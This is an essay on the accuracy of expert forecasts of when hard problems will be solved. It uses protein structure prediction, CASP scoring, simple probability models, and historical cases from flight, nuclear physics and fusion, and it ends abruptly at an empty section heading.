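# How well experts predict when hard scientific problems will be solved, with protein structure prediction as the case

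## The protein problem and how a predicted date is scored

Scientists working on a hard problem are often asked when it will be solved, and they often answer that a solution is decades away. Such an answer is a date forecast, a statement of when something will happen, given as a year, a range of years or a probability that it will happen by a certain year. Observers disagree about how useful these forecasts are. Some think they carry little information about the date, some think experts tend to name dates that are too early, and others think the pooled answers of a large panel are a usable guide.

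Protein structure prediction is a good case for comparing these views. The task is to compute a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It became a recognized problem around 1960, when the first protein structures at atomic resolution appeared (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, *The Protein Folding Problem*, 2008). It stayed open until 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning system from Google-owned DeepMind, largely solved it for single protein chains. Since 1994 the field has also tested its methods blind every two years, so we can compare people's predictions with a measured record.

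### Why the shape should follow from the sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which cells use twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each link a residue. In the watery conditions of a cell, most chains fold into a compact shape, the native structure, which determines which molecules fit against the protein and which reactions it speeds up. A biologist who knows the structure can start to work out the mechanism or look for a drug that blocks it. Measuring a structure in the laboratory is slow, while reading an amino-acid sequence is fast. Dill and MacCallum (2012) reported in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* that there were about a thousand times as many known sequences as known structures, and that the gap was still growing.

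Experiments that Anfinsen (1972) described in his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, give reason to expect that a computation could work at all. His group studied ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues whose folded chain has four chemical bridges, each joining two sulfur-bearing residues. They broke all four bridges and unfolded the chain. The eight sulfur-bearing residues can pair up in 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3 × 1), yet under normal conditions the chain returned to the one correct pairing and the enzyme worked again.

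In a further experiment, the group let the bridges re-form while the chain was still in concentrated urea, which keeps it unfolded. The result was a scrambled mixture with about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing of the ends would produce. The researchers then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the bridges break and re-form. Over some hours, the mixture turned into ordinary ribonuclease.

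Anfinsen inferred from this that a protein's native structure, in its normal surroundings, is the arrangement that gives the whole system the lowest Gibbs free energy (the quantity that a system at constant temperature and pressure tends to minimize). He called this the thermodynamic hypothesis. The sequence and the surroundings together determine the arrangement, so someone who knows both has, in principle, enough information to compute the shape. Dill and colleagues list insulin and a family of proteins called serpins as exceptions, because their working forms are stuck in a state with higher free energy. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, add that many proteins have more than one shape and some have no fixed shape.

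The computation looked hopeless for so long because a protein chain can take so many shapes. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal gave the classic count in a talk, *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), which survives in a listener's notes. He considered a protein of 150 residues with 450 adjustable angles, 300 of them rotations and the other 150 in the side chains that stick out from the backbone. With the angles specified to about a tenth of a radian, or six degrees, he put the number of configurations at 10³⁰⁰. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would be enough to give that figure. Real proteins fold in seconds, and Levinthal estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ configurations in that time. A random search would therefore cover at most about one part in 10²⁹² of the possibilities.

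Other estimates give fewer shapes, but still far too many for a protein to try one by one. Anfinsen considered a chain of 149 residues with two rotatable bonds each and two or three favored positions per bond, which makes between 4¹⁴⁹ and 9¹⁴⁹ shapes, or very roughly 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁴². Karplus (1997) calculated that a chain of 100 residues with 10⁷⁰ possible shapes, at 10⁻¹¹ seconds per shape, would need 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all. That is about 10⁵² years, while the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. Textbooks often credit a simpler calculation, with six shapes for each of 100 residues, to Levinthal's 1968 paper, but according to a letter in The Scientist, nothing like it appears there.

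The clash between these numbers and the speed of real folding is called Levinthal's paradox. Levinthal took it to show that proteins do not search at random. He thought that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local contacts, which then guide the rest of the folding. Anfinsen held that the final shape is the one with the lowest free energy, but Levinthal doubted that it had to be and suggested that it need only be stable enough to last. If the final shape depends on the folding route, a predictor may have to follow that route as well as find the shape with the lowest free energy. Levinthal's evidence came from mutant forms of a bacterial enzyme, which assembled only below 37°C but stayed intact up to 90°C once assembled. The slow step turned out to be the joining of two chains, so the experiment is less direct evidence of how a single chain folds.

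In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) later analyzed a simple model in which wrong local arrangements have slightly higher energy, by a few times the energy of ordinary thermal motion. That difference alone cut the search to a biologically realistic time. Dill and MacCallum describe folding as a funnel. A chain has many loose, high-energy shapes and few compact, low-energy ones, so random steps that go mostly downhill in energy reach the bottom fast. They also note that, as of 2012, this insight had not improved the methods computers use to search for structures. Protein folding, the physical process, and protein structure prediction, the computation, are separate problems, and progress on the first did not solve the second.

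### How a CASP round works

The blind test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the biologist John Moult started in 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they have measured, or are about to measure, before making them public. The organizers release the protein sequences but withhold the structures. Research groups submit their predicted shapes, which the field calls models. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structures and rank the groups.

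In the 2018 round, automated servers had 72 hours for each target and other entrants had three weeks, enough for slower methods and human judgment (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*). Predictors cannot see the structures they are predicting, and assessors do not know whose model they are judging. The rules for the latest round also bar assessors from competing in the part they assess and entrants from contacting them directly (CASP, 2026). CASP released that round's first targets at the end of April and its last by July 31, and scheduled a conference on the results for November 30.

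CASP has grown a good deal since 1994, when it had 35 groups and 24 targets, according to Dill and colleagues. Ninety-eight groups took part in 2018 and submitted more than 57,000 predictions. In the 2024 round, 110 groups took part and assessors judged results for 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

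Targets differ greatly in difficulty. If a protein's sequence resembles that of a protein whose structure is already known, a predictor can use the known structure as a template and adjust it. The hard targets, which CASP calls free modeling or template-free, have no such relative that a sequence search can find, so they test whether a method can get from sequence to shape without a template. Even the easier CASP targets are harder than everyday work. Bouatta and colleagues note that a recently measured structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict. Difficulty also varies between rounds, which could look like progress or hide it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked this for the 2018 round and found that the average difficulty of the hard targets had barely changed over three rounds.

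### What the score measures

CASP's main accuracy score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Assessors have used it since 1998, as Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016) note in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks one particular carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon. It then works out what percentage of these atoms lie within a given distance of their true positions. CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula:

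GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Pₙ is the percentage of residues within n ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). For each cutoff, the program looks for the overlay that brings the most residues within range. Suppose a model has 40% of its residues within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 96% within 8 Å. Its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 96) / 4 = 69. A residue within 1 Å counts toward all four percentages and one that is 6 Å off counts toward only one, so a close fit adds more to the score than a rough one.

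The older alternative, root-mean-square deviation, averages the squared errors over the whole chain, so one bad segment can raise it sharply. If a model of a 100-residue chain places 90 residues exactly right but a loose tail of ten lies 20 Å from its true position, its GDT_TS is 90. With the correct part aligned, its root-mean-square deviation is about 6.3 Å, which makes it look like a poor model.

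A random model scores about 20, or between 20 and 30 according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. Near 50, the topology, or overall course of the chain, is roughly right. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a 2020 blog post by AlQuraishi, a researcher in the field, puts accurate topology at about 70 and says that scores rise above 90 when small details, including side chains, are also correct. Above 95, a prediction is within experimental error. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and specialists set them slightly differently. Bouatta and colleagues, for instance, put "correct overall topology" at 70, while the CASP organizers put it at about 50. Dill and MacCallum took 85 as the score at which a model could be used to start a drug-discovery program.

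The formula uses only the positions of alpha carbons, so it does not measure side chains, although these are usually correct when the score is high. Measured structures also contain errors, so small differences between high scores mean little. The organizers concluded that scores for single proteins had nearly stopped rising by 2024 because most models already matched experiment about as closely as experimental error allowed.

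### What a forecaster states when naming a date

A date forecast needs a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding whether the predicted event has happened, ideally agreed on in advance. "Half the targets in a CASP round will score above 90" is a criterion anyone can check, unlike "someone will solve protein folding", since people have meant quite different things by "solved".

Forecasters most often give a single year, which is the least clear way to state a date. A scientist who says "2045" may mean the most likely year, the year by which a solution is more likely than not, or the year by which it is nearly certain. A median date removes this ambiguity because it is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. A panel's median date is usually the middle one of its members' median dates. But a median doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Someone who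 is confident that a solution will come between 2043 and 2047 can have the same median, 2045, as someone who would not be surprised by 2028 or 2120. Only a full distribution, with a probability for every year and some probability for "never", shows the difference.

In a simple model of the spread, an unsolved problem has the same chance p of being solved every year. The chance that it is still open after n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a median of 20 years, (1 − p)²⁰ must equal one half, so p = 1 − 2^(−1/20), or about 3.4% a year. With this value of p, the same formula gives the chance that the problem is still open after any other number of years.

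| Years from the forecast | Chance of a solution by then | Chance that the problem is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The middle half of the model's distribution runs from about 8 years to 40, and the middle 90% runs from about a year and a half to 86 years. The median is 20 years away, but the average waiting time is about 29 years, and the single most likely year is the next one, because the problem can be solved in a later year only if it remains unsolved through that one. A forecaster with exactly these beliefs could truthfully give any of these three answers to the question "when?"

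### Scoring one forecast and scoring many

A solution that arrives much earlier or later than experts predicted does not by itself show that their forecast was wrong. Suppose they put a solution 20 years off. If the yearly chance of a solution is constant, the problem has about a 16% chance of being solved within five years and a one in eight chance of still being open after 60.

This problem is not limited to this model. A median date splits the future into two halves of equal probability, so whichever half the event lands in, the forecaster gave it 50%. A single event can count heavily against a forecaster only if the forecast includes more than a median. Suppose one expert gives a 16% chance of a solution within five years and another gives 1%. If the solution comes in year four, the outcome favors the first expert by 16 to 1. But both experts could have given the same median date, so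 the median alone would not distinguish them.

If the medians in a set of forecasts are well placed, about half of the events should come before their median dates and half after. With 20 such forecasts on unrelated problems, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of the events will come early, so that result would be good evidence that the experts had set their dates too late. The problems need to be unrelated because one new method might solve a dozen of them together, and those dozen early arrivals would be closer to one surprise than to twelve. The test is also weak because it checks only where the medians lie, not how wide the distributions are. Forecasts that give full distributions can be checked in more ways. For example, of the events given a 10% chance of happening by some date, about one in ten should have happened by then.

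Forecasts whose dates have not yet passed can badly distort such a score. If experts in 2016 had given each of 100 unrelated problems a median date of 2036, and the constant yearly chance described all of them perfectly, about 29 would have been solved by 2026, all before their median date. Someone who scored only the solved problems would find the experts too pessimistic in every case, even though the example assumes their forecasts were exactly right. Anyone who gathers examples by starting from famous solutions runs the same risk.

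If all the median dates are the same, as in the example, the fix is to score only forecasts whose median dates have passed and to count a problem that is still open as late. When the dates differ, this method selects the forecasts with the earliest dates. If half of a panel in 2016 had said 2021 and the other half 2046, only the first half could be scored today, and its record might not be a good guide to the accuracy of the rest. A better method, which requires full distributions, is to add up the probabilities that the forecasters gave for a solution by now, over all the problems, and compare the total with the number solved. In the example, the forecasts add up to about 29 solutions by 2026, and 29 problems were solved.

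### Dates that recede

If the yearly chance of a solution stays at 3.4%, the median date remains 20 years away for as long as the problem is unsolved. A forecaster who said "2020" in 2000 should therefore say "2030" in 2010 and "2040" in 2020. The forecaster has made no error, even though these forecasts resemble the familiar joke about a technology that is always 20 years away.

Whether that excuse holds depends on the kind of problem. AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems, where competent people know which pieces have to fall into place, from scientific ones, where nobody knows the path and the solution "may take a year, a decade, or a century". If bridge builders are ten years into a 20-year schedule and still say they need 20 more years, something has gone wrong. But a scientific problem that depends on an unknown idea may show no progress until someone has that idea. The constant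 chance best describes this kind of problem.

This is only a model, and the real chance of a solution can rise or fall from year to year. Forecasters are usually unsure how hard a problem is, and years of failure are evidence that it is hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to imply a median of 10 years or 40 years. The combined median is about 19 years. After 20 years without a solution, the harder case is nearly three times as probable as the easier one, and the median is about 27 years away. The forecaster is right to move the predicted date about 28 years later, even though only 20 years have passed.

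The yearly chance of a solution can also rise as data accumulate and computers get faster. If it starts near zero and grows in proportion to the time elapsed, with the median again at 20 years, the probability of a solution within five years is only about 4%. The probability that the problem is still open after 60 years is about one in 500. After ten years without a solution, the median would be about 12 years away. Under this assumption, an early solution is stronger evidence against the forecast, and a forecaster who keeps pushing the date back is making a mistake. A single surprise can therefore count for nearly nothing or quite a lot against the same forecast of "20 years", depending on what the forecaster believed about the years in between, which few experts spell out.

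A constant chance of being solved each year can explain why one problem's predicted date keeps receding, but not why far more than half of a large group of problems outlast their median forecasts. If experts give a hundred unrelated problems a median of 20 years each, about fifty should be solved in that time. If ninety are still open after 20 years, the forecasts were far too early as a group, even though any one of those ninety results would be consistent with its forecast.

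## The view that "decades away" says little about the date

On one view, an expert who calls a problem "decades away" is mostly reporting that nobody yet knows how to solve it. A well-known defense of this view is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He argued that a new technology often looks decades away five years before it arrives, even to some of the scientists closest to it. Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to leave safety work until artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, was clearly close, and he doubted that any clear sign would come. He thought signs of progress would always be like smoke, which people often ignore when everyone around them looks calm, rather than a fire alarm, which people can obey without looking foolish.

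### Why a problem can look equally far off at two years and at fifty

Yudkowsky's central claim is that a researcher who cannot see how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty, and turns that feeling into a number such as "fifty years". He grants that people called powered flight decades away when it really was, but argues that they would have said the same if it had been close. One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Just before the last roll, the roller still expects to need 20 more, as in the model with a constant yearly chance.

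Most experts would also be slow to notice a change. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed group in the world is ready, and most experts are not in that group, so their own knowledge is weak evidence about the date. They also tend to judge the remaining work by the tools they have now, so they may be right about how hard the work is today but wrong about when it will be finished. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took for one computer science graduate to be able to do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

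He also describes a conference panel where prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other predicted that programs, which then scored 50 to 60% on Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), would not reach 80 or 90%. A few months later a new result reached about 70%, so the prediction had not been proved wrong when he wrote.

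Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence was not based on any model of progress. That is plausible, but his question was hard because answering it required knowing the exact limit of what is possible. Someone can be unsure what next year's marathon record will be and still be sure that nobody will run the distance in an hour. He allows some exceptions to his rule, such as a team that already sees how to solve its problem and can tell that it is close. He puts the usual limit of confident forecasting at one or two years.

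### Problems with no list of missing pieces

The argument works best for what AlQuraishi calls scientific problems, as opposed to engineering ones, because nobody yet knows how to solve them. As he points out in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, scientific problems don't necessarily take more work than engineering ones. Now that AlphaFold 2 has provided a path to a solution, he counts most of what remains in structure prediction as engineering, including proteins that contain metals or artificial amino acids. He thinks some of these cases may take more labor than the core problem did. The core problem turned out to be easier in some ways than the field had expected, but nobody could know that in advance. AlQuraishi had thought he understood it well, yet he predicted that it would be solved years later than it was. He regards the physical process of folding as an open scientific problem and says solving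 it could take 5, 10 or 100 years.

If he is right, a forecast of "twenty years" can be a schedule or a guess, depending on whether the forecaster can list what is missing and roughly estimate the work each item needs. Yudkowsky argues much the same about general AI. Knowing that it is decades away would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get, and people rarely know that until the problem is nearly solved.

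### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Yudkowsky's first example is that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The versions in circulation are all later recollections, and they disagree. The fifty-year figure comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on November 5, 1908, while accepting a medal, in which he confessed to having said that "men would not fly for 50 years", according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. Elsewhere he remembered predicting that people would fly someday, but not "within our lifetime", according to *Not within a Thousand Years*, a history page at Mississippi State University. Orville's version was "not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so his two versions roughly agree, and Orville's was probably exaggerated in retelling.

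Wilbur based the remark on a disappointing summer of tests. The brothers had taken a new glider to the North Carolina coast, where it produced much less lift than they had calculated. Their longest glide was 389 feet. Their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, said this was a record, but Wilbur compared the progress with the time and money spent and considered the experiments a failure. The brothers left camp on August 20, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. They made their first powered flights about two years and four months later, on December 17, 1903, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*.

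Wilbur sounded more optimistic four weeks after leaving camp. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a speech to engineers in Chicago on September 18, he said that people already knew how to build good enough wings and light enough engines. They still had to learn how to balance and steer the machine, and once someone had worked that out, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". In AlQuraishi's terms, he was describing an engineering problem with one task left.

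Wilbur was too confident about the wings. He and Orville had designed them from published figures that were unreliable, and that autumn the brothers tested more than 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel to get their own figures. Still, the speech is a better record of his considered opinion than a gloomy remark on the way home. Wilbur misjudged the date, if his memory was right, but he could say what was missing.

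### "Moonshine" and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy in a speech in Leicester on September 11, 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a newspaper report in which he says that anyone who claims we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge "is talking moonshine". That was true in 1933, but it doesn't predict when atomic energy would become usable. In Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors quote a stronger version from a biography, in which Rutherford thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever get commercially useful energy from the atom.

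Rutherford had good evidence about the methods then available. The year before, two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for very small energies), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If every proton carries a million electronvolts, the machine uses roughly six million times as much energy as the reaction releases. Rutherford could see no way to close that gap by improving the machines. But Badash and colleagues also report that in a January 1936 lecture he said a plentiful supply of slow neutrons might help, if they took little energy to produce. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. Less than three years later, uranium fission turned out to be such a source.

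Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was in London when he read about the speech. As Szilard told it, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that a reaction could keep itself going if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He did not know which element would do this, and his first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also wanted to test all 92 elements, but other physicists were not enthusiastic.

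By the last days of 1938 Szilard had given up as well, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, as Badash and colleagues recount. That December, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear sign that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Szilard heard about it in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

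This episode supports Yudkowsky better than the examples he chose, because Szilard wrote the letter at the time, after looking for this reaction for five years. He named no date, but he saw no way forward in the same month that the answer was found in Berlin.

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. The story comes from a memoir that Leo Szilard dictated about twenty years after the event, and it still appears in writing about AI risk, such as *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Around February 1, 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and that the subject should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and he put the chance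 at ten percent when Rabi asked for a number.

Fermi's 10% chance in favor means 90% against, so the figure in the essay is right. But he was judging whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which nobody had yet measured, and whether a chain reaction could follow, rather than forecasting a date. Szilard and a colleague saw the neutrons on March 3. Fermi's own experiment also showed them, and he was soon working with Szilard on a system of uranium and water. His doubt about the neutrons had lasted about a month. The first reactor ran on December 2, 1942, three years and ten months after the conversation. It is also only weak evidence against a forecaster when a single event he gave a 10% chance happens. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said about a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but he admits that he did not keep the source, so the claim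 should carry no weight until someone finds one.

The evidence about the field as a whole is better. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought of a bomb as a job for the next generation, if anyone ever built one. The first bomb exploded six years later. In April 1939 Niels Bohr told colleagues that it would take "the entire efforts of a country" to separate enough of the rare form of uranium for a bomb. He was roughly right about the scale of the work, which cost the United States two billion dollars, but he had not expected any country to do it.

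The size of Rutherford's error depends on what he was forecasting. Fission was discovered five years after his speech, and the first reactor ran four years after that. But as Szilard remembered the newspaper report, Rutherford was talking about energy on an industrial scale. According to *Fermi and Atoms for Peace*, the first nuclear submarine, which got all its power from a reactor, came in 1954, 21 years after the speech. Someone who had said in 1933 that useful atomic power was decades away would have been right.

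### Computer Go

The evidence for the last case is thin. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best in the world, in March 2016. Yudkowsky writes that people had earlier predicted that computers would master Go only shortly before general AI arrived. One reader asked who had said so, and remembered only a forecast, made a few years before 2015, that Go would take ten years or more. Another replied that Go had been on his own list and that computers had mastered it sooner than people expected.

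Those are separate predictions, one about a date and the other about an order of events. A program could beat the best players early, but that would not show whether the order was right. If the reader's memory is right, the forecast of ten years was several years too long. But the discussion includes no name, exact date or reasons, so Go adds little to the other cases.

### What the surprises can support

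These stories are famous because a surprise followed. Hardly anyone collects cases in which an expert correctly said "not soon." In a lecture in April 1914, Rutherford discussed a recent H. G. Wells novel in which people control the rate of radioactive decay and build atomic bombs. He said this did not look at all promising at present. The first controlled chain reaction came 28 years later. Rutherford gave almost the same judgment in 1933, but only the 1933 statement became a standard quotation.

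Forecasts that were too optimistic about the date are also forgotten. Badash and colleagues found a chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and a January 1933 headline that declared science ready to harness the atom's "vast force". Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute in January 1908 that French rivals had once predicted they would surpass him within three months, but two years later he was still waiting. In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked whether AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away since before he was born.

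The nuclear record gives Yudkowsky some support that the famous quotations cannot. If experts could sense a solution coming, they should have grown more hopeful as 1938 approached, and on the whole they did not. The chemist Frederick Soddy was convinced by 1915 that people would one day release atomic energy, and the physicist Francis Aston was optimistic in 1922. Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to recede as physicists learned more about nuclear reactions. Exceptions included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in 1935. Most of these people gave no dates, and historians selected the quotations, so they can't be used to score how well experts predicted.

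Badash and colleagues explain the surprise by saying that the optimists were thinking about how to make known processes more efficient, and that nobody foresaw a new kind of reaction. This explanation fits AlQuraishi's distinction. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky may have come closest to the right attitude when he wrote in 1922 that atomic energy was sure to come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century.

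The cases are good evidence that "decades away" does not rule out an early solution. One sound example is enough to show this, and the physicists of 1939 provide one. The cases do not support the stronger claim that the phrase carries no information about the date. That would be true only if experts called problems "decades away" just as often when a solution was near as when it was far. The cases cover only problems that were nearly solved, so they cannot show how experts talk about the rest.

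We would expect to find a handful of famous mistakes whether experts' forecasts of "decades away" are useful or nearly worthless, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 16 out of every 100 hard problems are solved within five years, and that experts call 8 of those 16 "decades away", along with about 80 of the other 84. Of the 88 problems given that forecast, 8 are solved within five years. The forecast is useful, because it lowers the chance of an early solution from 16% to about 9%, but a thousand such problems would still produce 80 wrong forecasts. Now suppose instead that experts say "decades away" about 15 of the 16, and still about 80 of the other 84. The chance of an early solution after hearing the forecast is then 15 in 95, still about 16%, so the forecast is nearly worthless.

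To tell these possibilities apart, we need forecasts gathered before the outcome was known. After the war, Time's *Atoms for Horsepower* asked a few experts when atomic power would arrive. Scientists already knew how to run a reactor, so what remained was largely engineering. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take decades. An executive at a chemical company said 15 to 25 years, two others said ten if work began at once, and the physicist John Wheeler said three to ten. Counting from 1945, the first nuclear submarine came after nine years, and the first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running within thirteen. Wheeler and the two who said ten did well, and Groves was too pessimistic. These are only a handful of answers, and they ranged from three years to several decades even for a problem that was largely engineering.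 But the magazine could not have chosen them for how they turned out, as people chose the remarks of Wright and Rutherford.

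## The view that experts set their dates too early

Other critics say that experts predict solutions too early. Researchers can see the next steps on their current route but not the obstacles nobody has met yet, and they often need funders to believe that a solution is near. On this view, Wilbur Wright's pessimism was unusual, and experts more often give a confident date that passes without a solution, so people should add some years to an expert's forecast. These critics usually cite nuclear fusion and human-level AI, where forecasts go back to the 1950s.

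### Seventy years of fusion dates

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. By 1955 the hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion worked, but the energy still had to be released slowly enough to run a power plant. That August the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that fusion would be producing useful electricity by 1975. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he called this estimate conservative, though some scientists thought it highly optimistic. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said fusion power was a long-range project without an unforeseen breakthrough.

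Bhabha may have promised a little less than that. Gateway House quotes him as saying that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, a prediction that a laboratory machine could fulfil. When journalists at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, asked how long it would now take, he answered twenty years minus two, according to Modern Power Systems.

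Later forecasters named later dates for fusion power. In February 1968 the physicist David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (2018). A government plan, ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), set a target of 1998 for a demonstration reactor. A 1980 law set a target of about 2000, and a 1990 advisory panel recommended 2025 (Dean, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, 2004).

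*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects such statements from 45 publications dated between 1985 and 2022. The entries for 1989, 2005, 2012 and 2016 in the table below come from its list.

| Stated in | Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Useful electricity from fusion | 1975 | Missed |
| 1958 | Homi Bhabha | The same | 1976 | Missed |
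| 1968 | David Rose | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | Missed |
| 1976 | ERDA, reference plan | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | Missed |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | Missed |
| 1989 | US expert committee | Large-scale commercial use | Probably 2030 or later | Not yet due |
| 1990 | US advisory panel | Demonstration plant | 2025 | Missed |
| 2005 | Authors of a book on fusion | Electricity on the grid | By 2035 | Not yet due |
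| 2012 | European fusion roadmap | Fusion electricity | By 2050 | Not yet due |
| 2016 | Author of a journal article | Commercial electricity | About 2026 | No plant running |

As of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies a grid, so every date that has passed is a miss. These misses amount to one fact counted several times, because the forecasters were all predicting the same event. The dates that can be scored today are also the earliest ones. The 1989 committee, which doubted that large-scale use would come before 2030, has not been wrong so far, and neither has Strauss.

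How far off Bhabha's twenty-year forecast for fusion power was depends on how sure he was of it. If twenty years was his median estimate, and the chance of success was the same each year, there was about a 9% chance that fusion power would still not exist after 71 years, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. But he called the date conservative, which suggests he was more than 50% sure of it. If he was 90% sure, the same assumption gives a chance of about one in 3,500.

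Some newer dates are slipping as well. Helion, an American company, once said its Polaris prototype could show net electricity (more than the machine consumes) as soon as 2024, and that its first power plant would produce electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has removed the 2028 prediction from its website, where it now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them. An executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030. Helion has also changed the prototype's goal from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion," which is much easier to meet, so meeting it would not fulfill the original prediction.

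In a survey of 56 private fusion companies, 71% expected a plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). In 2021, just over two-thirds of 35 companies had also named the 2030s. The forecast has stayed the same for five years, longer than most earlier fusion forecasts did.

### Whether a receding date is a mistake

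Takeda and colleagues asked whether the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away was true. They concluded that fusion had been 19.3 years away 30 years before they wrote, 28.3 years away 20 years before and 27.8 years away ten years before, and that it was 17.8 years away when they wrote. They called this accelerating progress.

The improvement looks less impressive as calendar dates. The figures match a curve fitted to the statements about a first demonstration plant, read at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which gives implied dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date moved more than 28 years later between 1992 and 2012, then stayed the same for the next ten years. It was an improvement that the date stopped slipping, but a forecast that is on schedule should do at least that well.

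The data are also rough. The study counts jokes as forecasts, on the theory that people repeat the number they believe. It counts one author's remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a prediction of 50 years, and does the same with a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The straight-line trends are not statistically significant, although the curved ones are. Takeda has also co-founded a fusion company, as he says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026).

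A predicted date can keep moving later without anyone making a mistake. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, for example, the expected wait never gets shorter. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with 60 years in the field describes a wait that grew. When the research programs were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, and when they were 20 years old, it was said to be 20 years away. Even this could come from honest ignorance of how long the problem will take. A forecaster who has no idea whether a problem needs ten years or a thousand might think that the chance of its still being unsolved halves each time its age doubles. After 10 years, that forecaster's median date would be another 10 years off, and after 40 years it would be another 40.

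That excuse applies when nobody knows how to approach a problem, but the American fusion planners of 1976 thought they knew how to approach theirs. ERDA listed the machines to build, in order: a test reactor already in the works, an ignition experiment, an experimental power reactor and finally the demonstration plant. Since this was an engineering schedule, there should have been a specific reason why it failed.

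### The money that never came

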